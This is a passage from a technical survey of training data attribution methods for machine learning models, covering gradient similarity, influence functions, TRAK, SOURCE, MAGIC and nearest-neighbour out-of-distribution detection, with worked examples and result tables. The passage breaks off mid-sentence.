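B's score in the logistic example is more than four times the size of A's, mostly because B's gradient is more than six times as long. An example with a very long gradient can get a large score for almost any query. Hanawa and colleagues found this in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Only a few training images had extremely long gradients, but the dot product repeatedly ranked them as the most relevant for queries of all classes, just as hubs recur in lists of nearest neighbours.

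Garima and colleagues had the same problem with a model that sorted Wikipedia articles by subject. They looked for the opponents of a biography of Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, which the model had correctly labelled "office holder". They first removed the training articles that the model misclassified, because these have large gradients and turn up as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated queries. The remaining opponents made sense. All three were labelled "artist", and they were about a Polish poet and an American pop singer who were both also politicians, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician.

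Cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the gradients, is now a common choice. *Influcoder* (2026) uses it to avoid giving too much weight to examples with large gradients. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), cosine similarity gave more coherent explanations than influence functions, which also correct for the curvature of the loss. The influence functions tended to return mislabelled or unusual images.

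However, the cosine ignores the size of the effect. By cosine, the gradients of A and C match the query's perfectly, while B's moderately opposes it. But one step on B raises the query's loss by 0.163, about five times as much as a step on A lowers it. Finding the training point that affected the query most requires the dot product. Credits based on cosine also don't add up to the total change in the query's loss, so a cosine of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any share of what the model learned. A very well-fitted example can still have a cosine of 1.00 even when another step on it would have no noticeable effect.

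A training example can score highly for many outputs because its gradient is long or because it points in a direction that most output gradients share. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) studies models that generate music, where some training pieces score highly for nearly every output. To check which cause applies, the paper compares the ranking of these pieces with two others, one by gradient length and one by cosine with the average direction of the output gradients. Scoring by the cosine between training and output gradients removes only the effect of length.

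### Checking the retrieved examples

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimal tests for methods that explain a prediction by a similar training example. The first compares how a method ranks training examples in a trained network and in a network with random parameters. If the two rankings are similar, the method does not reflect what the model has learned. The second checks whether the top-ranked example belongs to the class that the model predicted, since "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" does not explain the prediction. For the third, they randomly grouped a dataset's original classes into two new ones, trained a model to distinguish them, and checked whether the top-ranked example for a correctly classified query came from the same original class as the query. For example, if cats and frogs are in the same new class, a frog is a poor explanation for why a cat belongs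 there.

The tests used six datasets of images, text and tabular data, with 500 queries each time. The table gives the average share of queries that passed.

| How the examples are compared | Same class | Same original class within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of last-layer representations | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Cosine of last-layer representations | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine of all hidden layers together | 87.1% | 73.8% |
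| Dot product of loss gradients | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that, with C equally common classes, a method that picked training examples at random would pass 1/C of the time. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity between gradients, which was the only measure that did well on all three tests.

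The 99.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the label nearly guarantees a pass. In the last layer, the gradient cosine is the cosine of the errors times the cosine of the representations. In the ten-class example above, the cosine of the errors is 1 for two examples with the same label and about −0.11 for two with different labels. The test on the original classes is harder, because the model never saw those labels. On that test, the similarity of the errors alone did no better than chance. The gradient cosine beat the cosine of all hidden layers by only 1.5 percentage points, while results for each varied by nearly 20 points between experiments. The cosine of all hidden layers had failed the first test, because on some datasets it gave similar rankings for trained and random networks. Hanawa and colleagues describe both class tests as checks of whether an explanation is plausible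 to users. Passing them doesn't show that the retrieved example affected the prediction.

The label's strong influence also means that queries of the same class tend to get the same list of examples. Sarvmaili and colleagues measured this on four image datasets with TracIn, representer points and influence functions, all restricted to the last layer. Only 10% to 50% of the examples they returned were distinct. Their alternative, HD-Explain, uses gradients with respect to the input, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the log-probability of the label. It combines the similarity of these gradients with the similarity of the images using a Stein kernel, a formula from a statistical test of how well a model fits data.

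Sarvmaili and colleagues added slight noise to a training image, used the result as the query and checked whether each method returned the original. HD-Explain did so more than 80% of the time, while the other methods did so at most 10% of the time. But the test favours HD-Explain. The noise was so weak that a search by pixel distance, with no model, would almost always find the original. When the researchers instead flipped the images left to right, HD-Explain did worse because the pixels no longer lined up. They also ran TracIn on only the final checkpoint, where a well-fitted original has a gradient close to zero.

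### Task or answer format

For a language model, the label is a piece of text, such as a letter, a sentence or a page of reasoning. If a shared label makes the gradients of two images similar, a shared form of answer might make the gradients of two texts similar, even when the texts are about different subjects. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is.

The most influential case for the opposite view is *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing training data. From a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers, it selects the 5% that should best teach a target skill, given a handful of examples of that skill. It briefly trains the model on a random part of the pool, computes gradients at four checkpoints for a small set of added parameters, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It then ranks the pool by the similarity between each training example's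 update and the gradients of the target examples. It uses cosine similarity because a text's gradient is an average over its words or word fragments. Short answers have larger average gradients, so the dot product would select too many of them.

The language model Llama-2-7B scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher after training on the selected 5% of the pool than after training on a random 5%, across three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), BBH (reasoning problems) and TydiQA (questions about a passage, in nine languages). Selecting data with BM25, a standard search score that weights shared words by their rarity, gained at most 1.1 points over random selection. Selecting by similarity of representations did worse than random on all three benchmarks.

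Xia and colleagues conclude that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that need the same kind of reasoning. Their example is a question in Bengali about a passage. BM25 and representation similarity returned Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, such as hate-speech detection, while LESS returned an English example that also required answering a question from a given text. This shows that gradient similarity can match examples across languages. But answers to such questions tend to be short phrases in either language, so the two examples probably shared an answer format as well as a task.

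*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) separated task from answer format by rewriting five benchmarks in seven formats each. The benchmarks covered trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. Two formats asked for a judgement (true/false or yes/no), four asked for a choice among four options (marked A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4), and one asked for an answer in JSON, a notation for structured data. This gave 35 datasets, in which two datasets could share only a task or only a format.

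For 64 examples from each dataset, Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They left out the parameters that translate between words and numbers, so that shared vocabulary could not create similarity directly. They then averaged the cosines over all pairs of examples from two datasets, and corrected the average for how much gradients vary within each dataset:

corrected cosine = average cosine between A and B / √(c_A × c_B)

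Here c_A and c_B are the average cosines between different examples within datasets A and B, respectively. For instance, if c_A = 0.25 and c_B = 0.16, an average cosine of 0.08 between the datasets becomes 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

Datasets with different tasks but the same class of format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. For datasets with the same task but different classes of format, it was about 0.0, no higher than for datasets that shared neither. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held from the earliest checkpoints of two models' initial training and through the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

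Kim and colleagues then used simple rules to classify the answer formats of the examples LESS had selected. The rules agreed with manual labels on 27 of 30 examples. In the data selected for MMLU, whose answers are letters, letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the pool. Written-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the data selected for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the data selected for TydiQA. The BBH figure falls to 1.7 if every example from one source of written-out reasoning is counted as written-out reasoning.

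Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the data selected for MMLU as in the pool, but that was a rise from only 0.9% to about 3%. Since LESS selects 5% of the pool overall, it took roughly 18% of the available letter answers. If the ranking had depended on format alone, it would have taken nearly all of them. The share of long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection.

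Kim and colleagues dispute the explanation for LESS's gains but not the gains themselves, because data in the right format often does improve benchmark scores. They also note that their benchmarks are all question answering in English, that JSON is the only format in its class, and that they chose the division into formats themselves.

The design has two further limits. First, most of its answers are a single word, letter or digit, so almost all the content is in the question, which the loss doesn't cover. In a long answer, the content is part of what the model learns to predict. Second, the corrected cosine compares the average directions of whole datasets. Individual examples that share a format could still differ in ways that reflect their content, and those differences matter when ranking examples for one query.

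Content seems to matter more when the model learns from whole texts. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) took 1,000 web documents, reworded them without changing their meaning, for example by translation, and compared the gradients of the loss over each entire document. More capable models produced more similar gradients for versions with the same meaning. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, which applies to short answers to questions. For chat-style training data, the evidence is mixed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) inspects retrieved examples by hand. In several cases, examples found by representation similarity matched the query's task, while those found by gradients had no apparent connection with it.

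Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, try to make the gradients less sensitive to form. To show how unstable the rankings are, they first wrote five versions of the same target examples, with small changes in wording or layout, and selected the top 5% of a training pool for each. With LESS, the selections for two versions had an average Jaccard similarity of 48% on Llama-2-7B, so they shared roughly two-thirds of their examples. In the worst case, school mathematics on Qwen3-4B, the similarity was 13%, and two selections shared less than a quarter of their examples.

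To fix this, they use the gradients of a single layer. They measure how large each layer's parameter updates are and how much those updates vary between versions of the same example, then choose the layer that best balances size and stability. This was always a middle layer, between the 12th and 16th of 32 in Llama-2-7B. They then combine the gradient ranking with a ranking by text embeddings from a separate model.

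| Model | Similarity of selections: LESS | Similarity of selections: new method | Gain over random data: LESS | Gain over random data: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.2% | 58.3% | 0.66 points | 2.11 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 48.7% | 0.61 points | 1.04 points |

The gains are averages over five benchmarks. Most of the added stability comes from the choice of layer, since the single-layer gradients alone reached 56.4% and 47.0%. Computation time also fell from 74 to 21 hours on one graphics processor, because the method uses one checkpoint instead of four. But Gu and colleagues changed only the wording and layout of the target examples. They did not turn a multiple-choice question into a true/false one, as Kim and colleagues did, so it is unknown whether gradients from the middle layers would match examples of the same task when their answer formats differ.

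## Influence functions and the effect of removing an example

A gradient dot product estimates what one more training step on an example would do to the query's loss. The leave-one-out effect concerns a different change, removing the example and retraining the model. For a training example z and a query q, it is

L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ)

where θ are the parameters after training on all n examples, and θ₋z are the parameters after training on the other n − 1. A positive value means that the query's loss would have been higher without z, so z helped. Measuring this effect for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set would take 50,000 training runs. An influence function estimates all of the effects from one trained model.

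### From a small reweighting to removal

The derivation starts by reducing the weight of z slightly instead of removing it. The training objective becomes

J_ε(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − ε L(z, θ)

When ε = 0, this is the ordinary average loss, J. When ε = 1/n, the two terms for z cancel, and minimising the objective amounts to training without z. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the objective for a given ε. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

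∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) − ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move in each direction. The derivative dθ/dε is the rate at which the minimum starts to move as z loses weight. The influence function assumes that the minimum keeps moving at this rate until ε reaches 1/n:

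θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Without H⁻¹, the last expression would be the gradient dot product times a constant. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. When z is removed, the parameters move until the gradients of the remaining examples cancel out, which takes a much larger move in directions of low curvature than in directions of high curvature.

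Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 0.2), and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot product gives the first example a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.2. Dividing each parameter's term by its curvature changes the scores to 0.1 and 2, which reverses the order. The second example now scores higher because little else in the training data determines the second parameter.

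### A line through three points

Least squares is simple enough to compare the estimate with the truth. Take the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and fit a line y = wx through the origin by minimising the average of ½(wx − y)². The best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

w = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14 ≈ 1.643

Without (3, 6), the slope is 5/5 = 1.000. The influence function estimates this slope without refitting. The gradient of the loss on (3, 6) is (3w − 6) × 3 ≈ −3.214, and the average curvature is 14/3, so (1/n)H⁻¹ is 1/14. The estimated change is therefore −3.214/14 ≈ −0.230, which gives a slope of 1.413. The estimate has the right sign but is little more than a third of the true change of −0.643.

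The estimated change is too small because it is calculated with a curvature of 14, of which the point itself contributes 9. Removing the point leaves a curvature of 5, and −3.214/5 gives the exact change, −0.643. The same correction can be made using the point's leverage, which here is its share of the total curvature, 9/14 for (3, 6). Dividing the estimated change by one minus the leverage gives −0.230/(5/14) = −0.643, and so the exact slope of 1.000. This correction works for any point in a least-squares fit.

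| Removed point | Leverage | Estimated slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | 1.689 | 1.692 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | 1.827 | 1.900 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | 1.413 | 1.000 |

The uncorrected estimate is excellent for the point with little leverage and poor for the one that dominates the fit.

This correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic, so the curvature is the same at every slope and each point contributes a fixed amount to it. In a deep network, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so subtracting one example's contribution at the old parameters gives only another approximation. Retraining may also end at a different minimum, which can't be predicted from the curvature at the old one.

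Logistic regression has an approximate version of the correction. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) builds on it to develop an attribution method for networks, but leaves out the leverage term because it had little effect on the scores, presumably because one example among tens of thousands has little leverage. The larger errors in deep networks have other causes.

### What the damped estimate targets

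The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the curvature there is positive in every direction. Networks generally violate all these assumptions. Many have more parameters than training examples, so different parameters can fit the data equally well. The curvature is zero along the flat directions between these solutions, so H has no inverse. Developers also often stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. The curvature may then still be negative in some directions, and dividing by it reverses the estimated effect.

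The usual remedy is to replace H with G + λI, where I is the identity matrix. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters. For common losses, its curvature is never negative. The damping λ is a small positive number added to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, a direction with zero curvature in G gets a curvature of 0.01, so the calculation multiplies the gradient by 100 there instead of dividing by zero.

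This makes the formula computable but changes what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining normally starts from the initial parameters, while the influence function describes a movement away from the trained ones.
- Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters.
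- If training stopped early, continuing it without z changes the parameters partly because of the extra training.
- The influence function extrapolates in a straight line.
- In a large network, the program can compute H⁻¹ times a gradient only approximately.

In logistic regression all five were small. In the neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that leaves those three out, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

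(change in predictions on the training data) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the parameters at which training stopped. (A Bregman divergence measures the change in predictions.) The PBRF therefore describes how the model would change if one made it worse on z while keeping its predictions and parameters close to what they are now.

To compare the two targets, Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST and removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss.

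| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual figures are rough because they rest on only 20 removals per network, and for LeNet the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52, but the contrast is still clear. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, rather than being "fragile", as earlier work had called them. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. However, it does not measure whether the model would have given the same answer without an example.

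Later work has adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the damped Gauss-Newton form for language models and presents the scores as approximations of the PBRF. *Steering by Influence* (2026) likewise describes the damped score as the exact influence on the PBRF, meaning the PBRF's rate of change under a small reweighting. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its estimates against the PBRF instead of retraining on the reweighted objective. It matters which of these two targets a reported accuracy refers to, because a method in the table above scores 0.98 on one and −0.55 on the other.

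### Scoring a method against retraining

Removing a single example from a large dataset usually changes a prediction so little that differences between training runs can hide the effect. Most recent comparisons therefore remove groups of examples and use the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues proposed. The evaluator draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records the model's output for a query. The attribution method predicts each output by summing its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many queries.

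Suppose that separately removing four groups of training examples raises a query's loss by 0.10, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.05, and a method predicts rises of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The method ranks the largest and smallest effects correctly but swaps the middle two. The rank correlation is 0.8, even though every prediction is several times too large. An LDS of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relation between the predicted and actual orderings.

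The score depends on how much data the evaluator removes, and on whether the actual outputs come from one training run per subset or an average of several. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data and averaged their outputs, so one benchmark required 500 models. Other papers remove 1% and retrain once, so their scores are not directly comparable with Park's.

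A good LDS also does not guarantee that the top-ranked example for a query has a large effect, since a random group contains mostly unremarkable examples. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, therefore add a more direct test. They take correctly classified queries, remove the highest-ranked training examples for each, retrain, and check whether the network misclassifies the query.

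### Approximating the curvature

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. In practice, programs compute only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient, then take the dot product of that vector with each training gradient.

One way to do this, which Koh and Liang used, avoids storing the matrix. For a single number a between 0 and 1,

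1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + …

and the same series works for a suitably scaled matrix. An algorithm called LiSSA adds up the terms, estimating the curvature from a small batch of data each time. For a = 0.5, ten terms give 1.998, very close to the true value of 2. For a = 0.01, a hundred terms give only 63 of the required 100. Directions of low curvature therefore take the longest, and the calculation can need thousands of steps for each query. Stopping early has much the same effect as extra damping.

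Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) instead simplifies the matrix by ignoring the curvature between different layers and, within each layer, treating the inputs as statistically independent of the error signals that reach the outputs. Each layer's curvature then reduces to two small matrices, which the program can invert separately. One describes how the inputs vary together, and the other describes the error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices contain two million numbers instead of a trillion. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data.

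K-FAC needs one pass over the training data and EK-FAC needs a second, as Sindlinger and colleagues describe. The program can then reuse the result for every query. Finding the most influential examples still requires the gradient of every training example, which is a substantial part of the computation for a large dataset. In their experiments with language models, the EK-FAC correction did not clearly improve attribution. However, they checked whether high-scoring sentences contained the relevant grammar or fact, which does not test how well the scores predict the results of retraining.

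EK-FAC is fast, but more computation cannot remove its errors. The iterative method is slower and has no such fixed bias. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) combine the two in ASTRA, which uses the EK-FAC approximation to speed up the iteration. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. Across many tasks, with half the data in each subset, influence functions computed with ASTRA had an LDS of around 0.5, and averaging the scores from several trained networks often raised it to 0.6. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, whose simplifications are especially crude for convolutional layers.

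Some of the poor reputation of influence functions therefore comes from inaccurate calculation. This seems to conflict with the finding by Bae, Ng and colleagues that errors in computing the inverse were small compared with the other gaps, probably because the two studies tested the estimates against different targets. Bae, Ng and colleagues compared the estimates with individual networks retrained without one example, whereas Wang and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over training runs, which cancels much of the variation that no attribution method could predict.

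Wang and colleagues also found that the LDS fell considerably when they kept only the directions of high curvature. Methods that save computation by discarding low-curvature directions may therefore lose much of what distinguishes an influence function from a gradient dot product.

### Many retrained models: datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels score training examples without using gradients or curvature. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output for the query. A linear regression then predicts the output from a list of ones and zeros showing which examples each subset contained. Each example's coefficient is its score, and a penalty on the coefficients pushes most of them to zero.

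Datamodels do very well on the LDS because the regression fits the results of actual retraining. Park and colleagues treat them as a kind of oracle. But an accurate fit may require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models, which is feasible only for small networks.

TRAK approximates the same result with a handful of models. It first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. The problem then becomes a logistic regression in which the "input" for each example is the gradient of the network's output. These gradients have as many numbers as the network has parameters, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix to produce much shorter lists. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve dot products. If φ is an example's shortened gradient and Φ is the matrix of all the training examples' shortened gradients, the score is

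φ(q) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p_z)

where p_z is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of z. The middle term plays the role of the inverse Hessian, and the last gives little weight to examples that the model already fits well. TRAK averages the parts of this formula over several models trained on random subsets, then sets the smallest scores to zero.

Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, matched the LDS of datamodels on image and text classifiers with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. TRAK has done less well in later tests that removed fewer examples and used a single training run, as the comparison with MAGIC below shows.

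### Following the training run: SOURCE and MAGIC

An influence function uses only the final parameters, so it does not account for when in training the network was trained on an example. Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of a small change in an example's weight through every later training step. Each step with learning rate η multiplies an existing change in the parameters by 1 − ησ, where σ is the curvature in that direction. An early change therefore fades quickly in directions of high curvature but can persist in directions of low curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, less than 1% of a change remains after 50 steps if the curvature is 1, while 95% remains if it is 0.01.

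Exact unrolling requires the parameters at every step. By 2024 the largest network on which anyone had done it, according to Bae, Lin and colleagues, had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the training run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. For a segment of K steps, it multiplies a gradient in a direction of curvature σ by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

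When the curvature is high, this expression is close to 1/σ, as in an influence function. When the curvature is low, it levels off at ηK, because a finite number of steps can move the parameters only a limited distance. Overall, the expression is close to 1/(σ + λ), with λ = 1/(ηK). An influence function is therefore approximately SOURCE with a single segment, and the damping term λ, which otherwise looks like a numerical trick, represents the limited length of training. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, λ would be 0.1.

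The experiments used six checkpoints, so SOURCE needs about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. It predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for networks that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. Wang and colleagues later improved its LDS in most of their tests by computing the inverse more accurately.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximations by computing the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example, through the entire training run. Its algorithm, REPLAY, works backwards from the final step, adding each step's contribution to the derivative. REPLAY stores only some of the intermediate models and recovers the others by repeating the training steps from the nearest earlier checkpoint (*GUILD*, 2026). *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient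 Descent* (2025) introduced REPLAY and applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups containing 1% of the training data. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the existing methods TRAK and EK-FAC reached only about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the others did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes, whereas the other methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude.

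The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial parameters and the data order, so each method had to predict how one specific training run would have changed, whereas TRAK averages over models to predict typical behaviour. But a user asking about a particular model's answer usually wants to know about that model, and only MAGIC accurately predicted how a particular model would change.

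MAGIC computes the derivative exactly but only estimates the effect of removing an example. For the three points above, it would still predict a slope of 1.413 after training to convergence, because it also extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to complete removal. The extrapolation works well when each example is a small part of the data and gets worse as the removed group grows. The training process must also be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth and need modification. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then MAGIC cannot account for the data used in those steps.

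The main obstacle to using MAGIC is that each query needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single CIFAR-10 query took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, their running time hardly grows with the number of queries, whereas 500 queries with MAGIC would take about 125 hours. MAGIC therefore suits cases with one quantity of interest. *GUILD*, for example, uses it to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a robot's overall performance on a target task.

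In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to share computation among queries. One backward pass can compute the influence scores for any weighted sum of queries. Their method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of these sums and reconstructs each query's scores from the scores for the sums. They tested it on 500 queries against 300 retrained models for each fraction of training data removed. The tasks were CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 passages of children's stories.

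| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

SPELL keeps about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the passes. This was better than the other practical ways of combining queries that Chen and colleagues tried. A second method, MAGE, recovers the full table of scores more accurately on average than SPELL, but has a lower LDS. The average error depends mostly on the queries with the largest scores, while the LDS counts every query equally.

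### Two runs, two models

Two training runs on the same data can produce models that disagree about a query, and the training data cannot explain the disagreement. Such disagreements made Yadav and Chaudhuri's retraining experiment hard to interpret.

MAGIC deals with the problem by holding the randomness fixed. This requires control over the training process and a record of it, which an outside user of a finished model rarely has. The result also applies only to that run, and an example that led the model to a particular answer in one run may have made no difference in most others.

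Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead treat each trained model as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the training data. They predict how removing an example would change the whole distribution of outputs. Suppose that four runs on the full data all give a query a score of 2, and four runs without one example give 0, 0, 4 and 4. The average is still 2, so a method that compares only averages would assign the example no influence. But the variance has risen from 0 to 4, which makes any single run's prediction much less dependable.

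To make such predictions without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full data and use unrolled differentiation to estimate how each would change without the example. They then compare the two sets of outputs by their means, their variances or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match the other. In a small regression problem, removing the training point with the largest Wasserstein distance shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A different point had the largest effect on the mean. On MNIST, they used the method to find examples whose removal should change the variance a lot and the mean only a little, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

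Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long enough training, even when the loss has many minima. Under these assumptions, the formula does not need the single minimum that the classical derivation requires. The formula can be applied to models from many runs to estimate how the distribution of trained models would shift if an example were removed.

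This result only partly justifies influence functions. It applies to long training and small changes in an example's weight, so it does not remove the error from extrapolating to full removal, or the errors from K-FAC or random projection. It also supports claims about what tends to happen across training runs, which one model's influence scores may estimate poorly. The gains that Wang and colleagues obtained by averaging scores over several networks are consistent with this. Someone with only one finished model cannot tell from its influence score alone whether the same model would have answered differently if trained from the same starting point without the example.

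## Distance to the training data as a test for unfamiliar inputs

A list of nearest neighbours always has k entries, however little they resemble the query. If the query for a digit classifier is a photograph of a shoe, the list will still show ten handwritten digits, the ones whose representations happen to be closest. But those ten will probably be unusually far away, and a detector can use that distance to flag the shoe as unfamiliar. (SimplEx's residual does the same job for mixtures of examples, and other detectors use gradients.)

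### The distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe a simple detector of this kind. The program runs every training image through the network, takes its representation from the layer before the last and divides it by its own length. It does the same for the query, whose representation becomes z. It then finds the k-th nearest training representation, z₍ₖ₎, and uses the distance to it as the score:

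r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The detector flags the query as unfamiliar if this distance is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer computes the distance for familiar images that the network did not train on, and picks the value that 95% of these distances fall below. This requires no examples of unfamiliar images. The detector will wrongly flag about 5% of familiar images.

Dividing each representation by its length gives it length 1. The squared distance between two representations a and b is then 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so the detector ranks training images exactly as cosine similarity would. Sun and colleagues found that the detector works well only with this normalisation.

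The choice of k sets how many training images must be close to a query for it to look familiar. With k = 1, a single odd training image could make a strange query look familiar. Setting k = 50, as Sun and colleagues did for CIFAR-10, prevents this. But a kind of image with only thirty training examples will then tend to look unfamiliar, because its fiftieth nearest neighbour must be a different kind of image.

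Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested the detector on images from five other collections. They compared it with the Mahalanobis distance, an older measure that takes the distance to the nearest class average and gives less weight to directions in which the training representations vary a lot. The table gives the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

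| Unfamiliar images | k-NN distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.0% | 9.2% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 18.5% | 67.7% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Textures | 26.7% | 23.2% |
| Places | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Average | 29.1% | 37.9% |

The k-NN distance has a better average than the Mahalanobis distance but does worse on three of the five collections. It never does as badly as the Mahalanobis distance does on LSUN and Places, so someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect may reasonably prefer it.

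Changing how the network is trained helped more than changing the distance. Supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of images with the same label, cut the k-NN detector's average miss rate from 29% to 11%. It also raised the average AUROC, here the chance of ranking a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, to 0.979. The detector still missed 39% of images from CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs similar to the training images but with different classes.

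Distance-based detectors are generally less accurate on new classes that resemble the training classes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute part of this problem to training images with extreme representations. These outliers can be closer to images from similar new classes than to ordinary images from the training classes. Limiting each number in the stored representations to a typical range reduced the k-NN detector's miss rate by 5.65 percentage points on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist.

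### Disagreement among the neighbours' labels

An earlier method uses the neighbours' labels instead of their distances. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) find the query's 75 nearest training examples at every layer of the network. For each label j that the query x could have, the program counts the neighbours that disagree:

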